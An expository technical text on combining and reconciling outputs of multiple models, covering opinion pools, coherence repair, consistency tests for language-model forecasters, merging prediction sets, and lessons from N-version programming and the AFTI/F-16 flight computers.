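If two components each give a statement a probability of 0.7, both pools also give it 0.7. Whether this is right depends on the evidence behind the two reports. Suppose the statement had a probability of 0.5 before either component had any evidence. A report of 0.7 then means that the component's evidence favours the statement by 7 to 3. If both components used the same evidence, the second report adds nothing, and 0.7 is right. If they used independent evidence, the ratios multiply to give 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84. Independent here means that, once we know whether the statement is true, one component's evidence gives no further information about the other's.

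With prior odds $o_0$ and components whose odds are $o_1, \dots, o_n$, the general formula for independent evidence is

$$o = o_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{o_i}{o_0}.$$

The combined probability depends heavily on the prior. If the statement's prior probability was 0.9 and two components each assign it 0.7, then each component's evidence counts against the statement, and together they justify a probability of only 0.38.

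Dietrich and List call this approach multiplicative pooling. They recommend it when the components have private information, and geometric (or logarithmic) pooling when they share their information. Multiplicative pooling gives up the principle that the pool must adopt a unanimous view. That principle seems intuitive, but it is less compelling when the components reached the same view from different information.

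The software-update example shows how much the combined answer can change. Suppose the premises are independent and each starts with a probability of 0.5. Each model assigns 0.9 to the two premises it accepts and 0.1 to the one it rejects, so its probability of a justified release is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$.

| Method | Each premise | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model by itself | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.08 |
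| Linear pool | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Multiplying independent evidence | 0.90 | 0.73 |

All three models give the release a very low probability of being right, but if their evidence is independent, the release is probably right. For each premise, two models have evidence in favour and one has equally strong evidence against, so the combined evidence is equivalent to a single favourable report. The linear pool cannot produce this result, because it never gives the release a higher probability than the most favourable model does.

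The result depends on how strong the objections are. If each model gives the premise it rejects 0.01 instead of 0.1, the votes stay the same, but multiplying the evidence gives each premise 0.45 and the release 0.09. A failed test of the login page is a specific finding, so 0.01 is probably more accurate, in which case withholding the update would be right.

Multiplying evidence that isn't independent produces extreme overconfidence. Ten copies of a model at 0.7 would yield a probability of 0.9998, while either pool would stay at 0.7. This risk is serious for language models because they share many of their mistakes. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a method that estimates each language model's reliability without knowing the correct answers and combines the models' answer distributions. Using complete distributions instead of each model's top answer improved on majority voting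 by 8.4 percentage points, and weighting the models added another 5.5. But the combined confidence averaged 0.991, while only 76.9% of the answers were right. The models also agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent, which probably explains part of the gap.

A compromise is to take the geometric mean of the odds and raise it to a power fitted to past results. With an even prior, a power of 1 gives the logarithmic pool, and a power equal to the number of components treats their evidence as fully independent. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* summarises a study in which the best powers lay between about 1.2 and 3.9.

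Sometimes no formula can recover the answer from the components' reports. Suppose two components each see a different one of two fair coins, and the statement is that the coins match. Each component reports 0.5 whatever it sees, although together they have conclusive evidence. Gneiting and Ranjan call combining the information itself the ideal strategy, but acknowledge that this is often not feasible when the sources reveal only their forecasts. An ensemble's developer may have more choice than someone consulting human experts, because components can often report what they found along with a probability.

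### A single agent as a pool of sub-agents

Lee and colleagues apply opinion pools within a single neural network. Many networks compute a score for each possible output, then exponentiate the scores and rescale them to get probabilities. If the network computes these scores by adding contributions from several of its parts, its output is a logarithmic pool. Lee and colleagues therefore model an agent as a pool of sub-agents, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes. They interpret each distribution as both what the sub-agent predicts and what it favours.

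An outcome's value to sub-agent $i$ is the logarithm of the probability that the sub-agent gives it. The welfare gap compares the average value when outcomes come from the pool $P$ with the average value when they come from the sub-agent's own distribution:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o).$$

A sub-agent gains from joining the pool if $\Delta_i$ is positive. With only two outcomes, where the sub-agent gives the first one $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, the gap simplifies to

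$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

A sub-agent therefore gains only if the pool gives the sub-agent's more likely outcome a higher probability than the sub-agent does. If two sub-agents give the same outcome probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the pool lies between them, so the first gains and the second loses. If their probabilities are on opposite sides of 0.5, both lose. So two sub-agents with different views cannot both gain when there are only two outcomes.

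Linear pooling cannot make every sub-agent better off, regardless of the number of outcomes. An average of different distributions is more uncertain (has higher entropy) than its members are on average. Lee and colleagues show that the weighted average of the welfare gaps must therefore be negative, so at least one sub-agent loses.

With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every sub-agent. Suppose two sub-agents both assign a very high probability to a default outcome, and each assigns some probability to a different alternative.

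| | Default | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-agent 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sub-agent 2 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.934 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Linear pool | 0.89 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Each sub-agent gives the other's alternative a probability near zero, so the logarithmic pool moves probability to the default that both favour. With natural logarithms, both welfare gaps are about 0.04 under the logarithmic pool and about −0.10 under the linear pool.

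These gains don't measure accuracy. They depend on how probable a sub-agent finds the pool's outcomes, not on how probable it finds what actually happens. A sub-agent would do best if the pool made certain the outcome that the sub-agent considers most probable. If the true probability of the default is 0.89, the logarithmic pool is overconfident, yet both sub-agents count as better off.

The possibility theorem also doesn't imply that unanimous gains are common. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain. An agent's sub-agents may lose even when the agent gains from joining a pool. Any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be split into any number of different sub-agents that pool back to it, so finding such a split is no evidence that a network contains those sub-agents.

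The same caution applies to the paper's account of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful makes the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. The theorem shows that if a helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall output barely changes, something opposed to that persona must gain weight to compensate. Lee and colleagues stress that these personas are heuristic names for parts of the mathematical model and need not correspond to identifiable mechanisms in a trained network.

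### A test with fifteen language models

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested several ways of combining language models' forecasts. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, estimated probabilities for 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without being able to search the web. Newer models have since replaced many of the fifteen.

For the main comparison, Douven used the 94 questions whose answers became known after every model's training data ended. Two of the methods for combining the forecasts, logistic regression and a small neural network, were trained on 160 earlier questions. Logistic regression fits a weight for each model. Douven measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

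| Method | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model. However, answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, better than every method here except logistic regression. The arithmetic mean's forecasts were on the right side of 0.5 for only 51% of the questions. Much of the apparent benefit of learning could therefore come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. The logarithmic pool did even worse than the median, as expected with overconfident models, because it pulls strong forecasts towards 0.5 less than the linear pool does.

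Douven argues that the learned methods also exploited differences between the models' errors. In the logistic regression, models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to have larger weights, positive or negative. A model's accuracy had almost no effect on the size of its weight. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined probability. An opinion pool cannot do this, because its weights are never negative. The individual weights are unlikely to be stable, though, because there were so few questions.

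*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) gives better evidence that pooling does more than correct overconfidence. It compared learned linear pools of weaker language models with the same models recalibrated individually. In most of the 16 comparisons, the best pair outperformed the best recalibrated model.

Douven's study also shows how much training data can distort such tests. A model may have read the answer to an older question during training, in which case its forecast partly reflects recall. Among the models that could be checked, accuracy was between 5 and 26 percentage points higher on questions settled before their training data ended. On the initial 208 questions, the average of the five small models that Douven ran locally had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the average of the ten larger, company-hosted models. On the 94 uncontaminated questions, the difference was 8.9%, and Claude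 Opus 4.6 fell from second place among the individual models to ninth.

Even though contamination gave the models an advantage, they were far less accurate than the people betting on the same questions. On the initial set, the arithmetic mean of all 15 models' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.266, while the market's prices in August 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended, scored 0.132.

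## Reconciling estimates and prediction sets from different components

An opinion pool requires several answers to the same question. In many systems, each component answers a different question, but the answers can still conflict if the questions are related.

Suppose a parcel arrives on Friday only if its flight leaves on time (A) and a van is free at the other end (B). A model with flight data gives A a probability of 0.7, a model with van schedules gives B 0.6, and a model trained on past deliveries gives 0.2 to A and B both being true. Each component outputs a single probability, so each is consistent on its own, but the three probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The probabilities that A is false (0.3) and that B is false (0.4) add up to 0.7, so, as in the invoice example, "A and B" must have a probability of at least 0.3. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*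 (Hess and Levine, 2024) distinguishes conflicts like this from simpler ones in which some probabilities determine another exactly. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to that of "rainy".

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose the system's operator trades bets at these prices, where a bet on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The operator buys a bet on A for 0.7 and a bet on B for 0.6, and sells a bet on "A and B" for 0.2. The net cost is 1.1.

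| Outcome | Received for A and B | Paid out for "A and B" | Result after the cost of 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both true | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Only A true | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Only B true | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The operator loses at least 0.1 in every case, which is the amount by which 0.2 falls short of 0.3.

The guaranteed loss is a useful measure of incoherence, even though few AI systems bet. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against a set of probabilities could guarantee. In the parcel example, three bets of one unit guarantee a profit of 0.1, or about 0.033 per unit. They show that this profit per unit also measures the distance to coherence. Changing each of the three probabilities by up to about 0.033 is enough to make them coherent, and no smaller limit would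 be enough.

### Moving to the nearest coherent numbers

The obvious repair is to replace the three probabilities with the closest coherent ones. If we measure closeness by the sum of the squared changes, we find them by dividing the excess of 0.1 equally among the three. A falls to 0.667, B falls to 0.567 and "A and B" rises to 0.233.

The repaired numbers have a smaller total squared error whatever happens:

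| Outcome | Original error | Repaired error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both true | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| Only A true | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Only B true | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Neither true | 0.890 | 0.820 |

To see why, treat each set of three probabilities as a point in space. Each outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every true statement and a 0 for every false one, and the squared error is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the outcome points, so they form a convex shape.

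Let $q$ be the original forecast, $p$ the nearest coherent one and $v$ the outcome. The angle at $p$ between the lines to $q$ and $v$ must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from $p$ towards $v$ would stay inside the shape and come closer to $q$, so $p$ would not be the nearest point. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

$$\lVert q - v\rVert^2 \;\geq\; \lVert q - p\rVert^2 + \lVert p - v\rVert^2.$$

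The repair therefore reduces the error by at least the squared distance moved, which is about 0.003 here.

According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), the statistician Bruno de Finetti defined coherence both as avoiding a sure loss and as having no rival forecast with a lower squared error in every outcome. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extend the squared-error result to every continuous score on which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true probabilities. Each score has its own measure of distance, which the repair must use. If a forecast is already coherent, no rival scores better in every outcome.

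### Why the repaired numbers can still be badly wrong

The guarantee covers only the total error, so an individual forecast can get worse. If the flight leaves on time, 0.667 is a worse forecast than 0.7, so a customer who asked only about the flight gets a worse answer because of a conflict between other components.

The repair also does not take into account which component is mistaken. Suppose the flight model had no data on a strike and the correct probability of A is 0.3, while the other two numbers are correct. The repaired value of 0.667 is still more than twice the correct one, and the repair has made the other two numbers wrong.

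Repairing the estimates can even produce a certainty that was not in any component's output. The repaired numbers give "A or B" a probability of $0.667 + 0.567 - 0.233 = 1$, so a system that relied on them would treat a late flight and a missing van on the same day as impossible. This happens because the nearest coherent point lies on the edge of the coherent region, where the limit that the original estimates violated holds with equality.

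A developer who knows how reliable the components are can improve the repair by weighting the squared changes. If squared changes to A and B each count four times as much as a squared change to "A and B", the repaired numbers are 0.683, 0.583 and 0.267. The guarantee then applies to the weighted error.

### Panels and the order of repair

The same method can combine a panel whose members answer different questions. If several members answer the same question and no other constraint applies, the nearest single number is their average, so the method generalises the linear pool.

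In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested it on five human panels. In one, 47 business students each gave probabilities for 34 events about stocks, including compound events such as "this and not that". The students' forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.309. Repairing each student's forecasts separately reduced the error to 0.273, averaging the forecasts for each event reduced it to 0.286, and repairing the whole panel's forecasts together reduced it to 0.245. Joint repair was the most accurate method on all five panels.

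Finding the nearest coherent numbers is NP-hard in general, because it includes checking whether complicated statements can be true together. The study's algorithm instead repeatedly adjusts the numbers within small groups of connected statements to make them coherent. Some incoherence may remain between groups, but the total squared error never rises from one pass to the next. The algorithm processed the students' 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds, while an earlier method took hours.

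*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that a system can combine full sets of probabilities from several sources by repairing each set before averaging, averaging before repairing, or doing both in one step. The order can change the result. Suppose one source gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 as before, and another gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which is coherent. Their average is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which needs no repair. Repairing the incoherent source before averaging gives 0.583, 0.483 and 0.217. Averaging first seems preferable if the sources' errors are mostly noise, since some of the incoherence then cancels out.

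### Forecasts that must add up

Companies face the same problem with quantities. Suppose a courier's regional models forecast 40,000 parcels in the north and 70,000 in the south, while its national model forecasts 100,000. Adjusting the forecasts so that they add up is called reconciliation. The courier could replace the national forecast with the regional total of 110,000, or keep the national forecast and scale the regional ones down. It could also use all three forecasts by choosing the nearest set of numbers that adds up, which is about 36,700 for the north, 66,700 for the south and 103,300 in total.

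The actual numbers must also add up, so the geometric argument applies. Suppose 50,000 parcels arrive in the north and 60,000 in the south. Then each original forecast was wrong by 10,000. The repair reduces the sum of the squared errors by 11%, but the error for the north grows to 13,300.

Past errors can show how to divide the correction. If the regional forecasts are typically wrong by 2,000 and the national one by 6,000, and these errors are independent and average zero, each forecast should move in proportion to its squared typical error. The result is about 39,100, 69,100 and 108,200, with most of the correction applied to the national forecast because it is the least reliable. Reconciliation assumes that the forecasts should add up. If the national figure includes a region that neither regional model covers, reconciliation makes correct forecasts wrong.

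### Consistency tests for language models

When a language model answers related questions in separate sessions, its answers can conflict as those of separate components can, because no answer takes the others into account. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated groups of related questions about future events and applied ten consistency tests. One test checks whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, and another checks whether the probability of P times that of Q given P equals the probability of both. A model failed a test if its answers were at least as incoherent as giving 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation test on 58% of questions from prediction markets.

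Newer models are still incoherent, though by very different amounts. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 connected events about a stock's next-day return. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15, irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the answers less coherent. Asking about all 14 events in a single query removed almost all of the incoherence, so developers may be able to avoid much of the problem by keeping connected questions in one call.

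In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models' answers were consistent when they had to reason about something unstated, such as whether a news source is careful. Each model gave the probability of a claim directly. In separate calls, it also gave the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful and if it is not. The answers from the separate calls determine a probability for the claim, which should match the direct one. The average gap was about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but much larger for several other models.

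### Whether inconsistency predicts inaccuracy

Less consistent models tend to be less accurate, partly because better models are better at both. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The test with conditional probabilities was the best predictor, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92, while the negation test had a slightly negative correlation on questions generated from news articles. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

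Comparisons within a single model are more useful to a developer who has to decide which answers to check. Potash found that each model's answers were further from the truth where its gap was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two numbers far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But a developer cannot tell from the gap which number is wrong. On the items where Gemini 3.8 Flash was most incoherent, the probability worked out from its separate answers was usually closer to the truth than its direct answer. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was better on average.

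Consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation test and at least two of the other nine tests.

### Whether enforcing consistency raises accuracy

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that generates questions related to the original one, collects a model's forecasts for all of them and adjusts the forecasts to be coherent. This made the forecaster more consistent on the tests used in the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other tests or accuracy. The result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions, whereas the study measured accuracy on the original questions.

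Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several repairs on 1,587 forecasting questions. GPT-5.1 with web search made the original forecasts for each question and about six related ones. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all of them. They rewarded it for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. Inconsistency here means that probabilities that should add up to 1 don't.

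| Method | Brier score | Inconsistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained without access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed all the measured inconsistency either had little effect on accuracy or reduced it. Rewarding consistency had no detectable effect on the trained model's accuracy, but access to the reasoning made a large difference. With an explanation, a reader can see that one forecast rests on better evidence than another, which is impossible to tell from the numbers alone. Simple averaging also did well, and its accuracy was not significantly different from the trained model's.

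Recombining a system's answers can also greatly change its decisions. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) had two classification systems, Jev and Laya, sort customer requests into 150 specific types, either directly or through ten broad categories. For the second method, Joy multiplied the probability of each category by the probability of each type within it. A coherent system would give the same probabilities both ways. Going through the categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3, so a developer has to test which set of answers to trust.

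*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising incoherence during a model's training. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy such a penalty without forecasting any better, as the example of always answering 50% suggests. The evidence supports treating inconsistency as a sign that something needs checking, and repairing the numbers when later steps require coherent ones. It gives little reason to expect the repair alone to make them accurate.

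### Merging prediction sets

Components that output prediction sets can conflict too. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains a common way to build these sets. A developer trains a model on some past deliveries and measures its errors on others. With 99 measured errors and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 90th smallest error. If it is 1.5 days, the set for a new parcel contains every time within 1.5 days of the forecast. The set's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true time, is at least 90% if past and new deliveries are independent draws from the same distribution. A poor model has the same guarantee, but its sets are larger.

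Suppose $K$ models each produce a set with coverage of at least $1-a$ for the same parcel. Keeping only the answers that appear in every set gives a small result, but it misses the truth whenever any one of the sets does, so its guaranteed coverage is only $1-Ka$. With $a = 0.1$, this is 70% for three models and zero for ten. The result may also be empty, as when one set is "Thursday or Friday" and another is "Saturday or Sunday".

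Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, study the rule that keeps every answer found in more than half of the sets. It guarantees coverage of at least $1-2a$, however the models' errors are related. The proof is short. Let $M$ be the number of sets that miss the true answer. Each set misses it with probability at most $a$, so the average of $M$ is at most $Ka$. The merged set misses the true answer only if $M$ is at least $K/2$. If this happens with probability $r$, the average of $M$ must be at least $rK/2$. Therefore

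$$r\,\frac{K}{2} \leq Ka, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \leq 2a.$$

With $a = 0.1$, the merged set has coverage of at least 80%, and the guarantee is slightly better for an odd number of models. If three models each produce sets for 100 parcels, about 30 of the 300 sets can miss the truth. The merged set misses the truth only when at least two of the three sets do, so it misses for at most 15 parcels. This worst case occurs if each of the three pairs of models misses together on five parcels while the remaining model's set contains the truth.

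| Answers kept, with three models at 90% | Guarantee | Independent errors | Identical models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In all three sets | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| In at least two sets | 85% | 97% | 90% |
| In any set | 90% | 99.9% | 90% |

With two models, "more than half" means both, so the majority rule is the same as keeping only shared answers. The majority set can also be empty, for instance if three models each predict a different day, but Gasparin and Ramdas almost never saw this in their simulations. The merged set is at most twice as large as the average input set, and if the inputs are intervals, it is never larger than the widest one.

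Sets for different but connected quantities need another method, because they have no shared answers to count. Suppose the courier's models give 90% intervals of 35,000 to 45,000 parcels for the north, 60,000 to 80,000 for the south and 90,000 to 100,000 in total. The regions add up to at least 95,000, so if all three intervals are right, the total must be between 95,000 and 100,000. The north can then be at most 40,000 and the south at most 65,000. These narrower intervals are consistent with one another, but the guarantee that they contain the true numbers drops to 70%, because it depends on all three models being right. A developer who needs only the northern figure should keep the original interval and its 90% guarantee.

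## What agreement and disagreement between components show

A conflict between components is a reason to check them, but it does not always mean that one has a fault. Agreement can mislead too, because components may share a mistake. Engineers studied both problems in N-version programming long before language models existed. In this method, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote on their outputs.

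### Correct programs with different outputs

*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that correct programs can give completely different outputs if they compare calculated numbers with a fixed limit. Suppose a courier sends loads of more than 100 kg by lorry on Friday and all others by van on Thursday. Two programs add up the same parcels in a different order. One gets 99.9999 kg and books the van, while the other gets 100.0001 kg and books the lorry. Neither program has a bug; the totals differ because computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives either 0.6 or slightly more than 0.6, depending on which two numbers the program adds first.

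When three programs check their results against one limit, at least two reach the same decision, so a vote still works. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on software fault tolerance, explains how a second limit can remove the majority. Suppose two programs choose the van, whose route depends on whether the load takes up more than one cubic metre. If the volumes they calculate fall on different sides of that limit, the three programs make three different bookings, and the vote has no majority even though any of the bookings would be acceptable.

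Adding a tolerance would only move the boundary. If the programs treated any weight within 0.001 kg of the 100 kg limit as exactly 100 kg, the boundary would become 100.001 kg, and weights of 100.0009 kg and 100.0011 kg would still lead to different bookings. Rounding has the same problem at the point where it switches from one value to the next.

Brilliant and colleagues proved that no method of this type can work if each program applies it to its own number without communicating. The method would have to give any two neighbouring numbers the same value, so 1 would get the same value as 2, 2 the same as 3, and so on. Every number would then get the same value, making the comparison useless.

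Acceptance thresholds create the same problem for models that output probabilities. With a threshold of 0.8, a model that assigns a statement a probability of 0.801 accepts it and a model that assigns it 0.799 does not, although they hardly disagree. The system can avoid this by combining the probabilities before it applies the threshold.

Brilliant and colleagues proposed a confidence signal for programs. Each program signals the voter when a value it compared was very close to the limit, and the voter temporarily ignores that program's output. This works well if the program stores nothing between inputs, because the next input will probably be further from the limit. It can also work if the program regularly updates what it stores. For example, two programs that choose an aircraft's flight mode by height may disagree briefly as the aircraft passes the limit, then agree again as it climbs.

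The disagreement can last indefinitely if a program never revisits a close decision. One program may classify a sensor as failed and ignore it from then on, while another keeps using it. The chapter describes switching to a backup as the only practical solution in such cases. An AI agent that records a borderline judgement in its notes and later treats it as settled could cause a similar lasting disagreement.

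### False alarms in a fighter aircraft

The AFTI/F-16 was an American research aircraft with three flight computers that ran identical software. The computers compared their outputs, and a large enough difference counted as a failure. Their clocks were not synchronised, so they read the sensors at slightly different moments.

*Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* (Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall, 1984) describes how differences between the aircraft's three flight control computers caused false alarms. The computers ran control laws, the formulas that turn pilot commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Each computer changed its control laws independently when certain conditions arose, such as the pilot pressing a rudder pedal. The three computers therefore sometimes ran different control laws at the same time, and the system reported failures in equipment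 that worked.

*Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) reconstructs the most serious case, flight 44. The software reduced the effect of the rudder pedals below 170 knots, and the pilot was flying at about this speed with a pedal fully pressed. Sensor noise and the difference in timing gave the computers airspeeds that differed by 3 knots, so each let through a different amount of the pedal command. These amounts became the starting values for running totals, and the computers' outputs drifted apart. Each computer then declared the other two failed.

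The designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible. An analogue backup should have taken over, but another design mistake prevented this, and the pilot could not reset the system. The aircraft landed safely under the control of one computer. In 175 hours of test flights, the only actual hardware failure was in an electrical connector.

Engineers made the computers vote on the position of the relevant software switch before calculating their outputs, to stop them from running different control laws. Mackall describes one such fix that passed every simulation but failed on the first flight that repeated the original conditions. Each computer still used its own setting, even though the software took the vote correctly. Mackall recommended giving all the computers the same sensor values to address the problem on flight 44.

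Both repairs settle something the components share before they use it in later calculations. The same precaution makes sense for language models. If two models report different numbers of late parcels "last week", one may have counted the past seven days and the other the previous calendar week. Voting on the totals would hide the cause, so a developer should first give both models the same records and define "last week".

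*A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) explains how engineers set tolerances for unsynchronised computers. If an output changes by at most 10 degrees per second and the computers read their sensors up to 0.04 seconds apart, healthy outputs should differ by no more than 0.4 degrees. This limit fails when an output jumps, which can happen when the control laws change. Engineers then have to smooth out the jumps and find a workable tolerance by trial and error. A faulty computer can also go undetected for a long time if its output stays at a constant value between those of two healthy ones.

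Butler prefers synchronised computers with identical inputs. Their outputs should match exactly, so any difference is strong evidence of a fault. But the computers share every bug in their software, so their agreement is not evidence that the software is correct. Separately written programs can expose each other's bugs, though correct programs will sometimes disagree.

### How much agreement is worth

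Consider again two models that each err on 10% of questions, this time with yes-or-no answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so an agreed answer is right about 98.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6% of questions, and an agreed answer is right about 94.8% of the time. If one model is a copy of the other, they always agree, and an agreed answer is right only 90% of the time.

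Condorcet's jury theorem extends the optimistic case to larger groups. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability $p$ above 1/2, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which increases with $n$ and approaches 1. If $p$ is below 1/2, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows and its accuracy approaches 0.

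Correlated errors can stop the improvement well short of certainty. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each voter is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions but only 30% of the time on misleading ones. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. Even if the voters err independently on any particular question, their errors are correlated across questions because they all do badly on the misleading ones.

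| Voters, each right 70% of the time | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one question in five misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80.4% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 80.0% |

A large group of voters gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so near-unanimity doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Going from nine voters to 101 slightly lowers accuracy, because nine voters occasionally get a misleading question right by luck.

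The formula for the effective number of votes comes from comparing variances. If each vote has variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the average of $n$ votes has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent votes has variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the earlier formula, $m = n/(1 + (n-1)r)$.

In the example with misleading questions, the correlation between two voters' errors is about 0.19. Nine votes are then worth about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 5.25. This effective number of votes is a limited guide to accuracy, because it rises from 3.6 to about 5.0 when the group grows from nine voters to 101, while the majority's accuracy falls slightly.

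### Do separately written programs fail independently?

The case for N-version programming depends heavily on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. The students worked separately, all from the same specification for a missile-defence program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a reference program.

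The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. According to Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, common causes included a weak grasp of geometry and a poor understanding of the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The study met resistance, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some supporters of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about it.

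In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on a million further inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

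Using different programming languages did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most faulty programs contained a geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points when they form an obtuse triangle.

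Ron and colleagues then simulated majority votes for all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all failures by individual programs. Voting was much less effective against shared mistakes. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed on 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that nearly all the failing groups contained at least two programs with the same mistake about circles.

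The new experiment also shows the consistent comparison problem. Knight and Leveson had given every student the same function for comparing numbers with a tolerance, because small rounding differences had looked like failures in an earlier study. Ron and colleagues gave the agents this function too. Its tolerance grows with the size of the numbers. The reference program checked whether an angle was smaller than a limit just below 180 degrees, while programs by one of the Gemini models checked whether 360 degrees minus the angle was larger than a limit just above 180 degrees. These tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the tolerance made them disagree in very close cases. Ron and colleagues counted the disagreements as failures by the Gemini programs, although the specification did not settle which test to use.

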